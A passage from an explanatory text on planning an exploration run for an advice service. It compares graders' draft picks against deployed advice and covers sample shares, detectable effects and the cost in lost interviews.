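The third comparison is weaker than the service might like. With these shares, it would take about 15,000 explored cases to detect the 2.5 points that a grader's choice among 16 drafts added in the earlier example. The service could give random drafts a larger share, but it would then learn less about whether to adopt either grader.

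The right shares depend on what the service cares about most. By the square-root rule, giving each grader's pick three times the share of the phoning draft makes sense if the service cares nine times as much about the error in each grader's estimate as about the error in the phoning draft's. A service that suspected the graders shared a blind spot would choose different shares. It should also use the same unfamiliar action for the whole run, because rotating through five would leave about 160 people for each, too few to judge any of them.

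The pool excludes edited versions of the deployed advice because their effects are probably too small to detect with 8,000 cases. It also excludes deliberately weak advice, since the graders can score it without anyone receiving it. A grader built later can use the saved drafts, but only about 100 of the 8,000 people will have received its pick if that pick is not the phoning draft or a draft that G or H chose.

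In this pool, 4.5% of people receive something other than the deployed advice. If none of them got an interview, the overall interview rate would fall from 20% to 19.1%. If their advice lowered their interview rate by 1 percentage point on average, the service would lose about 72 of 32,000 interviews.

The service should keep the shares fixed until the run ends. Zhu and Kveton warn that simple averages can be biased when earlier results influence what people receive later. When the 30-day outcomes are complete, the service can choose new shares for the next run and average the serving probabilities over both runs.
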